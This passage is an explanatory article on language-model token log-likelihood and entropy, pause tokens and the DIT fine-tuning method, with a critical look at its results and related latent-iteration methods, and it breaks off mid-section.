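# Adding computation at a language model's least likely tokens, and whether those tokens show what the model does not know

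## Token probabilities and the computation spent on each token

A language model is a neural network that predicts text one token at a time. A token is the unit the model reads and writes, usually a word or part of a word. At each position, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of being next. These probabilities are used to train the model and to generate text, and researchers also treat them as a measure of the model's confidence. One family of fine-tuning methods finds the tokens in a training text to which the model gave the lowest probability and adds computation just before them. The best known, Dynamic Inserting Tokens Training (DIT), is based on the assumptions that a low probability marks low confidence and that low confidence marks missing knowledge. Whether these assumptions hold depends on what the probabilities measure, and whether adding computation there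 makes sense depends on how the network uses computation.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers, and sends the vectors through a stack of layers. It uses the last layer's vector at each position to compute the probabilities for the next token. One run of the model over a text is called a forward pass. The computation at each position uses nothing from later positions, so a single forward pass over a finished text gives a probability distribution at every position. Generating text takes longer because the model has to run again after adding each new token.

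Write $x$ for a prompt, $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ for the response that follows it, and $\theta$ for the model's parameters. The probability of the token that actually comes next is

$$p_t = P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

and its logarithm, $\log p_t$, is the token log-likelihood. It is zero when the model was certain of the token and grows more negative as the token becomes less likely. Its negative is the training loss on that token. Adding up over the response gives the cross-entropy loss:

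$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Pretraining, the long first stage of training, lowers this loss on a large body of general text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then lowers it on example answers to the kinds of prompts the developer cares about. Papers often report perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A model that always splits its probability equally among four candidate tokens, one of them correct, has a perplexity of 4.

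### Low likelihood and high entropy

The log-likelihood concerns one token, the one in the text. Entropy concerns the whole distribution, whichever token then comes:

$$H_t = -\sum_{v} P_t(v) \log P_t(v),$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary and $P_t(v)$ is the probability of $v$ at position $t$. Entropy is low when one candidate has nearly all the probability and high when many candidates share it.

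Suppose a text begins "My favourite season is" and the model gives spring, summer, autumn and winter a probability of 0.25 each. Whichever season follows, its log-likelihood is $\ln 0.25 = -1.39$, and the entropy is 2 bits. Now suppose the text begins "Once upon a" and the model gives 0.97 to "time", 0.02 to some other word and 0.01 to "midnight". The text is Poe's *The Raven*, so the next word is "midnight". Its log-likelihood is $\ln 0.01 = -4.61$, while the entropy is only about 0.22 bits. "Midnight" has a lower log-likelihood than any of the seasons, even though the model was less uncertain, because the model put most of its probability on a different word.

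"Midnight" is the main trouble spot if the two positions are ranked by log-likelihood, but the season is if they are ranked by entropy. Entropy is the loss to expect if the next token were drawn from the model's own distribution. For the season, the expected and actual loss are both 1.39 nats (2 bits). For "midnight", the expected loss is 0.15 nats and the actual loss is thirty times that.

Such cases are fairly common in fine-tuning data. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (Diao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls tokens with low probability and low entropy "Confident Conflicts", and argues that probability alone cannot separate them from tokens the model is unsure about. In its example, a model that assigns high probability to "ball" has to learn "truncated icosahedron".

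### Reference text and the model's own output

The meaning of a low log-likelihood also depends on whether the model wrote the text itself. In SFT, the model scores reference tokens written by a human or, often, by another model. For example, Diao and colleagues fine-tuned models of 4 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics solutions written by the much larger Qwen3-235B. A model can also score tokens that it has just generated.

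Take a model that always writes its most probable token, with probability $p_{\max}$. Every other candidate has a log-likelihood at least as low, so the weighted average that makes up the entropy cannot fall below that token's loss:

$$H_t \geq -\log p_{\max}.$$

If the model always picks its most likely token and that token had probability 0.25, the entropy was at least 2 bits. A low likelihood in such text always means a spread-out distribution, so the "midnight" case, where the model strongly favors a different token, cannot arise. If the model samples tokens in proportion to their probabilities, the case can arise, but only one time in a hundred. In reference text, which was written without the model, there is no such limit on how often it arises.

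When Diao and colleagues plotted probability against entropy, the tokens that models had generated themselves fell into regions of high probability or high entropy. The SFT text also had a prominent cluster of tokens low in both. Evidence that a model's probabilities are informative about its own answers therefore does not necessarily apply to reference tokens. Papers sometimes conflate the two kinds of token. *Learning to Insert [PAUSE] Tokens for Better Reasoning* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025), which introduced DIT, defines the method by scores on the target sequence, but its description of the experiments refers to the likelihood of "the generated output token".

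### The same computation for every token

A standard transformer uses the same layers and parameters to predict every token, however hard the token is to predict. It does about the same amount of computation for a comma as for the last digit of a long product. Raposo, Ritter and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture-of-Depths*, describe transformers as spreading their arithmetic operations uniformly across a sequence. Attention does take a little more computation late in a text, where there are more earlier vectors to process, but that increase depends on the token's position rather than its difficulty.

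Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Think Before You Speak*, put the constraint in terms of vectors. To predict token $K+1$, each layer has exactly $K$ vectors to work with, one for each preceding token. In simplified form, a layer turns the vector $\mathbf{v}_k$ into a new vector $\mathbf{v}'_k$ in two steps:

$$\mathbf{a}_k = \mathrm{LN}\big(\mathrm{Attn}(V_{1:k}, V_{1:k}, \mathbf{v}_k) + \mathbf{v}_k\big), \qquad \mathbf{v}'_k = \mathrm{LN}\big(\mathrm{FF}(\mathbf{a}_k) + \mathbf{a}_k\big).$$

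Attention (Attn) gathers information from the vectors $V_{1:k}$ at positions 1 through $k$, the feed-forward network (FF) processes the result, and layer normalization (LN) rescales it. The number of times these steps run depends on how many tokens precede the prediction, which depends largely on how the text happens to be worded.

Some architectures spend more computation on some tokens than on others. In the design of Raposo and colleagues, a learned router picks a fixed number of tokens for a given layer to process, and the rest skip that layer. *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2025) describes LongCat-Flash, a released model with 560 billion parameters, most of them in small sub-networks called experts. A router sends each token to a few experts, some of which return their input without any computation, so a token uses between 18.6 and 31.3 billion parameters, 27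 billion on average. In a smaller test at equal average computation, this variable scheme reached a consistently lower loss than a fixed one.

### Pause tokens

A pause token is a token with no meaning that adds computation by lengthening the input, without changing the architecture. If $M$ pauses follow token $K$, each layer computes $K+M$ vectors before the model predicts the next real token from the last pause's vector. Each layer processes the pauses in parallel, so they add computation without adding sequential steps. Written reasoning does add sequential steps, because the model must finish one token before starting the next. Goyal and colleagues estimate that 10 pauses after a 100-token prompt add only about as many operations as two more layers would in their 24-layer model.

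Earlier experiments with meaningless tokens had given little. Lanham and colleagues had in 2023 appended periods to the prompts of existing models and found no benefit. Goyal and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the ICLR conference in 2024, suspected that a model has to learn to use the extra positions. They pretrained transformers of 1 billion and 130 million parameters on 200 billion tokens of C4, a collection of web text, once in the ordinary way and once with pauses at random places making up 10% of each sequence. The loss skips every position whose next token is a pause. The model reads such masked pauses but never learns to predict them:

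$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pause}} = -\sum_{k \notin S} \log P_\theta(\tilde{y}_{k+1} \mid \tilde{y}_{1:k}), \qquad S = \{k : \tilde{y}_{k+1} = \text{pause}\},$$

where $\tilde{y}$ is the text with pauses inserted. Since sequence length stayed fixed, the pause-pretrained models saw a tenth less real text. Fine-tuning followed on nine tasks, with either no pauses or a block of 10 or 50 between the prompt and the answer. The main comparison used whichever of the two block sizes scored better.

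With pauses in both stages, the 1-billion-parameter model beat ordinary training on eight of the nine tasks. The table shows scores for six of them, as percentages averaged over five fine-tuning runs. Where there are two figures, they are for 10 and 50 pauses.

| Task | No pauses | Pauses in fine-tuning only | Pauses in both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 36.4 | 36.6 / 40.2 | 51.7 / 55.9 |
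| CommonSenseQA | 26.9 | 28.8 / 28.7 | 34.8 / 32.3 |
| Natural Questions (fact recall) | 23.6 | 24.3 / 23.9 | 24.9 / 26.9 |
| Web Questions (fact recall) | 13.7 | 9.0 / 12.4 | 13.8 / 16.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 7.5 | 6.9 / 6.5 | 8.5 / 7.7 |
| HellaSwag (sentence completion) | 37.8 | 37.9 / 37.8 | 37.7 / 37.8 |

The strongest evidence here comes from SQuAD, where the gain is nearly 20 points with pause pretraining and under 4 without it. The GSM8K results are weak evidence either way, because their standard deviations range from 0.3 to 1.0 points, about the size of both the gain and the loss. The smaller model gained on six tasks but did not improve on SQuAD. This surprised Goyal and colleagues, who had thought a small model might need the extra capacity more.

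Adding pauses only in fine-tuning gave mild gains on about five tasks and no gain or a loss on the rest. Goyal and colleagues conjecture that ordinary pretraining biases a model towards quick computation, and that a short fine-tuning run does not undo this bias. This limits the method's practical use, since few people can afford to pretrain a model. Goyal and colleagues named making delays work on a standard pretrained model as the most pressing next step, and DIT is one attempt to do so.

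Later work found that some large models benefit from filler, ordinary text such as a count from 1 to 300, even without pause training. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (Greenblatt, 2025) tested models on 907 fairly easy competition problems that they had to answer immediately, without written reasoning. Filler raised the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 from 45% to 51%, but GPT-4.1's accuracy barely changed. On a separate set of arithmetic problems, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 53% to 32%, and DeepSeek V3, a Chinese open-weight model, showed no significant gain. Yet *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) found that filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% on small systems of equations and from 54% to 72% on questions that add a number to a recalled fact. The benefit evidently depends on both the task and the model.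 Both studies measured it where the model could not write out its reasoning, which is when spare positions should matter most.

Pretraining with pauses now also takes less compute. *Almost Free State Prediction Separation* (Langford, Godey and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that gives each prediction its own computation without taking up a position in the sequence. The paper reports a lower next-token loss than a matched control throughout training.

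The fine-tuning result now has a counterexample. In *Catch Your Breath*, Galashov, Jones and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Google's ordinary Gemma models with one to three pauses after every token. With three pauses and the same kind of loss that Goyal and colleagues had used, the 4-billion-parameter model's perplexity on C4 fell from 10.67 to 10.36. After further training on GSM8K, its accuracy on that benchmark was 53.2%, against 47.6% without pauses. They suggest that the difference from the earlier result may lie in the regular placement of the pauses and in how they numbered them. The amount of training probably matters too. Their fine-tuning set held 6.4 million sequences of 2,048 tokens, or about 13 billion tokens of general web text, which is closer to continued pretraining than to fine-tuning on a few thousand worked problems. The model with three pauses also processed four times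 as many positions as the baseline.

Appended pauses still give mixed results with a more usual fine-tuning set. In *Towards Understanding Pause Token Fine-Tuning Dynamics*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on 83,000 mathematics problems and separately on 100,000 coding examples. Pauses between prompt and answer lowered the average mathematics score by 0.9 points relative to SFT and raised the code score by 1.4. The same number of masked pauses at step boundaries (the ends of reasoning steps or lines of code) raised both scores by about 2.5 points. In their notation, a rule $g$ selects where the pauses go. The masked loss above applies whatever the rule, and an empty $g$ gives ordinary SFT. In DIT, $g$ selects the positions just before the least likely reference tokens.

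## Inserting pauses before the least likely tokens

DIT is ordinary fine-tuning, except that before training on an example, the model runs over it once to find where the pauses should go. Kim, Kim and Thorne designed it for models pretrained without pauses, for which Goyal and colleagues had found that adding pauses brought little benefit. They spread five single pauses through the answer instead of putting one block of pauses before it.

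### The algorithm

Each training example consists of a prompt $x$ and a reference answer $y$ of $N$ tokens. DIT handles it in four steps:

1. The model reads the prompt and the answer in one forward pass, which gives the log-likelihood of every token in the answer.
2. DIT picks the $M$ answer tokens with the lowest log-likelihoods. It ignores the prompt, since the model will never have to write it.
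3. It inserts one pause directly before each of these tokens.
4. The model trains on the lengthened answer, with the pauses masked.

Kim, Kim and Thorne set $M$ to 5 for all their main experiments, regardless of the answer's length or how well the model predicts it. DIT has no probability threshold for inserting pauses, so even an answer made up entirely of likely tokens gets five pauses.

Write $B$ for the set of selected positions. The masked loss given earlier then splits into two sums:

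$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DIT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t \in B} \log P_\theta(y_t \mid x, \tilde{y}_{<t}, \text{pause}) \;-\; \sum_{t \notin B} \log P_\theta(y_t \mid x, \tilde{y}_{<t}),$$

where $\tilde{y}_{<t}$ stands for the answer so far, with any earlier pauses. It has one term for each real token, as in SFT, and every term has the same weight. What differs is the context. For a token in $B$, the prediction comes from the vector at the pause instead of the vector at the preceding word, and all later predictions are made with the earlier pauses in view.

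One of the paper's illustrations uses a reference answer in which Natalia sold 48/2 clips in May. DIT puts a pause after "sold", so the model has to predict "48" from the pause. In Kim, Kim and Thorne's experiments, Phi-2 reached 56.33% accuracy on GSM8K when the pauses were masked, but only 47.15% when it was trained to predict them as well.

The scoring pass is the main extra cost. If a forward pass costs $F$ and a backward pass, which computes the changes to the parameters, costs $B_{\text{back}}$, then each iteration costs

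$$\text{SFT: } F + B_{\text{back}}, \qquad \text{DIT: } 2F + B_{\text{back}}.$$

DIT cannot reuse the first forward pass for training, because each inserted pause changes the vectors at all later positions. A backward pass usually takes about twice as much arithmetic as a forward pass, so with its extra forward pass DIT needs about a third more computation than SFT. Kim, Kim and Thorne call this increase minor.

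They count the scoring pass as part of every iteration, which implies that DIT rescores each example with the model's current parameters. The pauses in a given answer can therefore move as the model learns over the three epochs (passes through the training data). They do not report how far the pauses moved.

### Training with pauses, answering without them

Pauses provide extra computation only where they are present. According to the paper, DIT inserts them during training but not when the fine-tuned model answers a question. Of the methods compared, only the baseline that appends pauses to the prompt also adds them at inference.

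DIT's rule could not run at inference, because it uses a token's probability to decide whether to put a pause before that token, and during generation the model has not yet chosen the next token. The model would not produce pauses by itself either, because the mask means it is never trained to predict them. A developer could insert a pause wherever the entropy was high, but that would be a different method.

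DIT, as Kim, Kim and Thorne define it, does not adjust token placement during inference, though some of their paper's wording suggests that it does. An appendix introduces its examples as data with the pause token "used during training and inference", and one of them, the duck-egg problem discussed below, is the first problem in GSM8K's test set. But the pauses in these examples are in reference answers, which a model is not given when it takes the test. A survey, *Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), wrongly lists DIT among methods that adjust token placement "during inference".

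If the model answers without pauses, it does no more computation per token than a model trained with SFT, so any gain must come from how the pauses changed its parameters during training. Such a gain is harder to explain than one from extra computation, because training and testing no longer match. At the five hardest positions of each answer, the model was trained to predict the next token from a pause. At test time it has to predict such tokens from the preceding word, a prediction that DIT removed from training at those positions. Kim and colleagues (2026), a different group, also say that pauses affect training in ways that remain when the pauses are gone.

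### The duck-egg example

The paper shows one marked-up answer for each dataset. In the GSM8K problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, and the question is how much she earns per day. The reference answer computes 16 − 3 − 4 = 9 on its first line and 9 × 2 = 18 on its second. The third line gives the result after four hash signs, which mark the final answer in GSM8K.

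The printed answer has six pauses, although $M$ is 5. The paper does not explain the extra one, and the examples for the other two datasets have five each. The table lists what comes before and after each pause, assuming that the fourth and fifth surround the line break before the answer marker.

| Pause | Text before it | Token after it | Plausible reason for the low likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
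| 1 | "Jan" | "et" | Unclear, since the question names Janet |
| 2 | "sells" | "16" | Many other continuations, or doubt about what to calculate |
| 3 | "a day." | line break | The line could have gone on |
| 4 | "market." | line break | The line could have gone on |
| 5 | line break | "####" | Unfamiliar format |
| 6 | "####" | "18" | Unfamiliar format |

Only the pause after "sells" could plausibly show that the model can't solve part of the problem. A model that could not work out how to find the number of eggs left over would give a low probability to "16", which begins the right calculation. But a model that could work it out would also give "16" a low probability if it gave much more to other continuations, such as "the remaining eggs" or "9".

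The line breaks are a matter of style. The model does not know the answer marker and can learn it, but the marker is a convention of the dataset and has nothing to do with eggs or arithmetic. The "18" after the marker repeats a number from the line above. A weak model might go wrong in the two calculations, but neither result, 9 or 18, has a pause before it when it first appears.

The model that scored the example had probably seen few or none of the GSM8K training answers, because the pauses fall around the marker. All of these answers end in the same way, so training on a few hundred should be enough to make the marker almost certain. If DIT rescores examples during training, the pauses should move early on from the marker to less regular parts of the text.

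The pause inside "Janet" is the hardest to explain. After "Jan", and with the name in the question, "et" should be one of the easiest tokens in the answer to predict. The paper prints no scores for the example, so the cause is unclear. The scores may be misaligned with the tokens by one position. The improbable token would then be "Jan", which opens the answer and has many alternatives. The example from AQUA-RAT, a set of multiple-choice mathematics problems, would also fit this explanation, because it has pauses just after "If", "Let" and a dash, all of which are hard to predict. But this is a guess from a few examples, and some of the other pauses fit the stated rule just as well.

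In the third example, a short Python function from the programming benchmark MBPP, all five pauses come at the ends of lines, each before a line break and an indentation. In Python, indentation determines which instructions belong to a loop, so an error there can break the program. These positions are also step boundaries, and a method that placed pauses at line ends would have chosen them without any scoring.

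### Results on three models and three datasets

Kim, Kim and Thorne fine-tuned three open models from 2023 and 2024: Microsoft's Phi-2 (2.7 billion parameters) and Phi-3 Mini (3.8 billion), and Meta's Llama 3 (8 billion). The training sets contained 5,610 problems for GSM8K, 70,104 for AQUA-RAT and 282 for MBPP. A GSM8K or AQUA-RAT answer counts as correct if its final result is right. For MBPP, the model gets one attempt at a program, which must pass all three of the problem's tests.

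They compared DIT with SFT and with three other ways of placing pauses. One put five pauses at random places in the answer. Another appended five to the prompt, following Goyal and colleagues. The last, an idea from Herel and Mikolov (2024), put one after every word, which adds 27 pauses to the duck-egg answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Its last two columns, calculated from the others, give the difference between DIT and SFT and the standard error of that difference, assuming the two scores came from independent samples of test problems.

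| Model and dataset | SFT | Random | Appended | After every word | DIT | DIT minus SFT | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2, GSM8K | 51.63 | 54.20 | 52.38 | 39.04 | 56.33 | +4.70 | 1.9 |
| Phi-2, AQUA-RAT | 40.15 | 32.03 | 41.43 | 17.03 | 43.38 | +3.23 | 1.5 |
| Phi-2, MBPP | 14.0 | 0.0 | 10.4 | 5.4 | 17.4 | +3.4 | 2.3 |
| Phi-3 Mini, GSM8K | 78.84 | 75.43 | 79.45 | 73.84 | 78.62 | −0.22 | 1.6 |
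| Phi-3 Mini, AQUA-RAT | 62.46 | 48.00 | 63.22 | 19.83 | 62.82 | +0.36 | 1.4 |
| Phi-3 Mini, MBPP | 32.2 | 17.0 | 29.6 | 22.4 | 32.2 | 0.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama 3, GSM8K | 65.04 | 60.95 | 63.83 | 64.06 | 66.86 | +1.82 | 1.8 |
| Llama 3, AQUA-RAT | 70.71 | 54.92 | 72.18 | 19.25 | 69.96 | −0.75 | 1.4 |
| Llama 3, MBPP | 12.6 | 9.4 | 11.0 | 9.2 | 14.0 | +1.4 | 2.1 |

DIT beat SFT in six of the nine comparisons, tied in one and lost in two. Its average gain was 3.8 points on Phi-2, the smallest model, and 0.4 points over the six comparisons with the other two models. Kim, Kim and Thorne describe DIT as consistently better than SFT and earlier insertion methods, which fits the Phi-2 results but not the rest. Pauses appended to the prompt beat DIT in three cases: Phi-3 Mini on both mathematics datasets and Llama 3 on AQUA-RAT.

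DIT's large margins over random placement and over a pause after every word are less informative than they look. AQUA-RAT questions have five options, so guessing would score about 20%, and all three models trained with a pause after every word scored between 17% and 20%. In training, these models predicted nearly every new word from a pause, but as far as the paper describes it, they were tested without pauses. That mismatch alone could explain the low scores. Accuracy fell less on GSM8K, where the models were trained on less than a tenth as much data and with a lower learning rate.

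The random baseline seems to have had another handicap. In the printed examples, its pauses split the words "My", "should" and "option", each normally a single token, so random placement changed the text as well as where the pauses fell. A model trained on such examples learns to write "optio" followed by "n". DIT avoids this because it works with whole tokens. If the training data looked like the examples, broken words may account for some of the poor scores, including Phi-2's zero on MBPP, because one misspelled name is enough to make a program fail. A fair test of whether low likelihood picks good positions would need random pauses that fall only between tokens.

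### How large the gains are compared with the noise

The GSM8K test set has 1,319 problems. For two accuracies $a_1$ and $a_2$ measured on independent samples of $n$ problems each, the standard error of the difference is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{a_1(1-a_1) + a_2(1-a_2)}{n}}.$$

For Phi-2 on GSM8K, the standard error is 1.9 points, so the gain of 4.7 points, or 62 problems, is about 2.4 standard errors. Phi-2's gain is 2.2 standard errors on AQUA-RAT and 1.5 on MBPP. No other difference between DIT and SFT exceeds one standard error. Llama 3's gain on MBPP is 7 problems out of 500, and Phi-3 Mini's loss on GSM8K is 3 out of 1,319. The average gain for Phi-3 Mini and Llama 3 is 0.4 points with a standard error of about 0.8, so it is compatible with both no effect and a gain of two points.

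These calculations are somewhat too pessimistic in one respect. Both versions of a model faced the same problems, so problems that both solved or both failed add no noise to the comparison. What counts is how many problems only DIT solved ($b$) and how many only SFT solved ($c$). The difference in standard errors is then approximately

$$z = \frac{b - c}{\sqrt{b + c}}.$$

If the two versions of Phi-2 had disagreed on, say, 300 GSM8K problems, the net gain of 62 would be 3.6 standard errors instead of 2.4. Kim, Kim and Thorne note that on this dataset DIT corrected the SFT model's errors more often than it introduced new ones, but they do not give the counts.

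The calculations are too optimistic in another respect, because they leave out the variation between training runs. Fine-tuning the same model twice, with the examples in a different order, gives two somewhat different models. The paper reports one score per method and doesn't measure this variation. It does give two SFT scores for Phi-2 on GSM8K, 51.63 in the main results and 52.08 in a preliminary experiment, and so two headline gains, 4.7 and 4.25 points. The variation should be greatest for MBPP, which has only 282 training problems.

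The evidence for an effect is therefore reasonably good for Phi-2, but there is almost none for the other two models. The effect also did not carry over to a newer model, Qwen3-1.7B. Kim and colleagues found that DIT scored 68.01% on GSM8K with that model, against 82.41% for SFT, a gap far too large to be sampling noise.

### The number and length of the pauses

Kim, Kim and Thorne also varied the number of pauses for Phi-2 on GSM8K, the combination with the largest gain. Besides five single pauses, they tried 1, 3, 7 and 10. Five worked best, and they found no consistent trend favouring more or fewer pauses.

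Noise would also produce a lack of trend. The paper's plotted scores for different numbers and lengths of pauses lie roughly between 53% and 56%. Each accuracy in this range has a standard error of about 1.4 points, and five independent scores with that much noise would span about 3.2 points on average even if all five settings were equally good. Using the same test problems for every setting narrows the expected span, while differences between training runs widen it. Five pauses may be the best choice, but the experiment cannot show it. If five pauses did well partly by chance, the 4.7-point gain is also somewhat too high, because it comes from the same setting.

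The second experiment kept the five positions and lengthened the pause at each to 3, 5, 7 or 10 tokens, up to 50 in total. Accuracy fell as the pauses got longer. Kim, Kim and Thorne suggest that longer pauses delay the calculation of the next token too much. Goyal and colleagues had found that the better length depended on the task.

There is a simpler explanation if the model answers without pauses during the test. Longer blocks of pauses make the training text less like the text the model will have to produce, and they add no computation during the test to compensate. The result fits poorly with the view that hard tokens need more computation, since two or three pauses should then help more than one. It does not refute that view, because the model had no pauses during the test, when the extra computation would have been useful.

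### Four premises

Kim, Kim and Thorne give a reason for choosing the least likely tokens. Their argument can be laid out in four premises:

1. A low log-likelihood means that the model has low confidence at that point.
2. Low confidence means that the model is missing knowledge.
3. A pause at that point helps the model predict the token.
4. Accuracy on the task therefore rises.

They cite three works for the link between likelihood and confidence. *Posterior calibration and exploratory analysis for natural language processing models* (Nguyen and O'Connor, 2015) examines whether the probabilities that language-processing models assign match how often the models are right. *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Jiang and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that looks up information when the model's next sentence contains improbable tokens. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*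 (Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) tests whether models can judge their own answers.

All three deal mainly with a model's own predictions or answers, as does the paper's explanation that when a model generates a low-probability token, the candidates' probabilities must be close together. But DIT scores reference text, where a token can have a low probability even when the candidates' probabilities are far apart, as the "midnight" example showed.

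They cite Jiang and colleagues and Kadavath and colleagues again for the step from low confidence to missing knowledge, and add two more papers. Dong, Quirk and Lapata (2018) estimated the confidence of systems that translate sentences into formal commands, and Varshney, Luo and Baral (2022) studied how question-answering systems can use outside information efficiently. The duck-egg example casts the most doubt on this step from low confidence to missing knowledge, since at most one or two of its six pauses come before anything that could be called knowledge of the problem.

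Galashov and colleagues similarly object that DIT cannot distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which more knowledge would remove, from aleatoric uncertainty, which would remain even for a fully informed predictor. Uncertainty about where a solver will end a line is largely aleatoric, so a model could know everything about eggs and arithmetic and still be unable to predict it.

The paper's measurements give mixed evidence on whether pauses help prediction. During training, the loss on real tokens was higher with the pauses than without them, so at first the pauses made prediction harder. Kim, Kim and Thorne regard this as useful because it makes the model train harder on difficult tokens. After training, the 20 lowest log probabilities on GSM8K test problems were higher and less spread out for the DIT model than for the SFT model.

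It is unclear what that comparison measured. The paper describes the plotted values as averages, but they run from about −20 to −35. A model that always writes its most probable token cannot produce such averages, because even with Llama 3's 128,000-token vocabulary, that token's log-likelihood is never below −11.8. The values may be sums over 20 tokens, which would put the average between −1 and −1.75. Either way, higher probabilities for the least likely tokens do not show that the model is more likely to be right, since a model can also assign higher probability to its mistakes.

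Finally, accuracy on these benchmarks depends on the final result or on whether the program works, so predicting a token better raises accuracy only if the outcome depends on that token. Predicting "16" better after "sells" might lead the model to the right calculation, but Janet's earnings remain $18 even if the model gets better at predicting the line break after "market."

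## Other signals for deciding which tokens get more computation

DIT chooses positions by the log-likelihood of the reference token. Other methods choose them by the entropy of the model's distribution, by whether the model's most probable token is wrong, or by the output of a decider, a small network that learns to pick tokens. Most of them also replace pauses with latent iteration, in which a token's internal state passes again through all or some of the model's layers before the model makes a prediction. Unlike pauses, latent iteration adds sequential steps.

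### What the signals measure

In the earlier season example, suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.28 to spring and 0.24 to each of the other seasons. The table compares three signals for that text and for "Once upon a".

| Text | Next token | Log-likelihood | Entropy | Top prediction wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "My favourite season is" | spring | −1.27 | 2.0 bits | No |
| "My favourite season is" | autumn | −1.43 | 2.0 bits | Yes |
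| "Once upon a" | time | −0.03 | 0.22 bits | No |
| "Once upon a" | midnight | −4.61 | 0.22 bits | Yes |

Entropy cannot distinguish "midnight" from "time". Log-likelihood can, but it is almost the same for "spring" and "autumn", whose probabilities differ by only 0.04. The wrong-prediction signal is binary, so it separates "spring" from "autumn" despite this small difference and groups "autumn" with "midnight".

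The signals overlap, because a token with a probability above 0.5 is always the top prediction. So when the top prediction is wrong, the reference token has a log-likelihood of −0.69 or lower. But a reference token that unlikely can still be the top prediction, as "spring" is.

The log-likelihood and wrong-prediction signals both need the reference token, so neither is available when the model generates an answer. The model can still compute the probability of its top prediction, but this only measures how concentrated the distribution is, much as entropy does. Entropy and a decider's output do not depend on the next token, so they are available during generation too. A method that uses the reference token in training can generate without extra computation, as DIT does, or it can train the model or a decider to predict which tokens the signal would have selected.

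Ideally, extra computation would go where it improves the prediction most. For a second latent iteration, the improvement is

$$G_t = \log P^{(2)}_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log P^{(1)}_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where the superscript is the number of iterations. Log-likelihood, entropy and wrong predictions measure difficulty instead. If nothing in the text reveals the writer's favourite season, "autumn" is hard to predict, but a second iteration has nothing to work with.

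### Latent steps below a probability threshold

*Latent Thoughts Tuning* (Liu, Min and Cheng, 2026) uses the same signal as DIT but also trains the model to place the extra steps itself. In the first of three training stages, the model learns to write out solutions to GSM8K problems through ordinary SFT. It then scores those solutions in a forward pass, and the method inserts a random number of placeholder tokens, possibly none, before each reference token whose probability is below a threshold. The threshold is 0.7 for the models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, which get up to two placeholders at each position, and 0.6 for the 8-billion-parameter model, which gets up to four. These thresholds are lenient enough to include tokens with probabilities above 0.5, which the model already predicts correctly.

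A pause token enters the model as the same vector every time. The placeholder's input vector instead depends on what the model computed at the previous position. In the second stage it is the hidden state there, a vector produced by one of the last layers. In the third stage it is a mixture:

$$\mathbf{z}_t = \alpha\,\mathbf{h}_{t-1} + (1-\alpha)\sum_{v} \hat{P}(v)\,\mathbf{E}(v).$$

Here $\mathbf{h}_{t-1}$ is the hidden state, $\mathbf{E}(v)$ is the input embedding of token $v$, and $\hat{P}$ is the model's next-token distribution, restricted to the most likely tokens. Liu and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.6. The sum keeps the mixture close to the vectors the model normally receives as input. Because each placeholder depends on the output from the position before it, the model must finish one latent step before starting the next.

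The model learns from the training data where placeholders tend to occur, and it generates them itself when it answers a question. It generally produced more of them on harder questions, most clearly at 8 billion parameters. In one printed answer, two placeholders come before the first heading and another comes before "46", an age that the model only had to copy from the question. As in the duck-egg example, these placeholders do not seem to mark gaps in the model's knowledge.

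Liu and colleagues trained three Llama models on GSM8K and tested them on that benchmark and three other sets of arithmetic word problems. The table gives average accuracy in percent. The last four variants each change one part of the method, and Liu and colleagues ran them only on the two larger models.

| Method | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on written solutions | 29.9 | 50.5 | 61.7 |
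| Latent Thoughts Tuning | 36.4 | 52.4 | 68.8 |
| Static allocation of latent steps | – | 48.5 | 62.1 |
| Pause tokens in place of latent steps | – | 41.1 | 61.6 |
| Latent steps ignored during the test | – | 43.3 | 62.3 |
| Hidden states without the mixture | – | 44.4 | 45.3 |

The gain over SFT is 6.5 points at 1 billion parameters, 1.9 at 3 billion and 7.1 at 8 billion. At 3 billion it comes entirely from MultiArith, a test of 180 problems, since both methods average 48.3% on the other three benchmarks. The 8-billion-parameter baseline also looks weak. SFT scored 49.5% on GSM8K and Latent Thoughts Tuning scored 58.1%, but Kim, Kim and Thorne had reached 65.04% with SFT alone on the slightly older Llama 3. This comparison is rough because the two papers' training settings differ.

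Static allocation lowered scores by 3.9 points at 3 billion parameters and 6.7 at 8 billion, which Liu and colleagues take as evidence for choosing positions by confidence. But the static variant leaves out the whole second stage of training, so the drop may come partly from the changed training schedule. A cleaner test, which they did not run, would put the same number of latent steps at random positions or before tokens the model found easy.

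The pause variant is the most relevant to DIT. Replacing latent steps with pauses lowered the score by 11.3 points at 3 billion parameters and 7.2 at 8 billion. The smaller model then scored 9.4 points below SFT and the larger one scored level with it, even though the pauses were present during the test. So pauses before improbable tokens did not help here. One possible reason is that the model had to learn to predict the pauses itself, which had also lowered Phi-2's accuracy in Kim, Kim and Thorne's experiments.

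### Iterating only where the top prediction is wrong

Fu, You and colleagues (2026), in *Think-at-Hard*, a paper at the ICML conference, start from the wrong-prediction signal. They call a token hard if an ordinary SFT model's top prediction differs from the reference token. Hard tokens get two iterations and all others get one:

$$d_t = 1 + \mathbf{1}\big[\arg\max_v P^{\text{SFT}}_t(v) \neq y_t\big].$$

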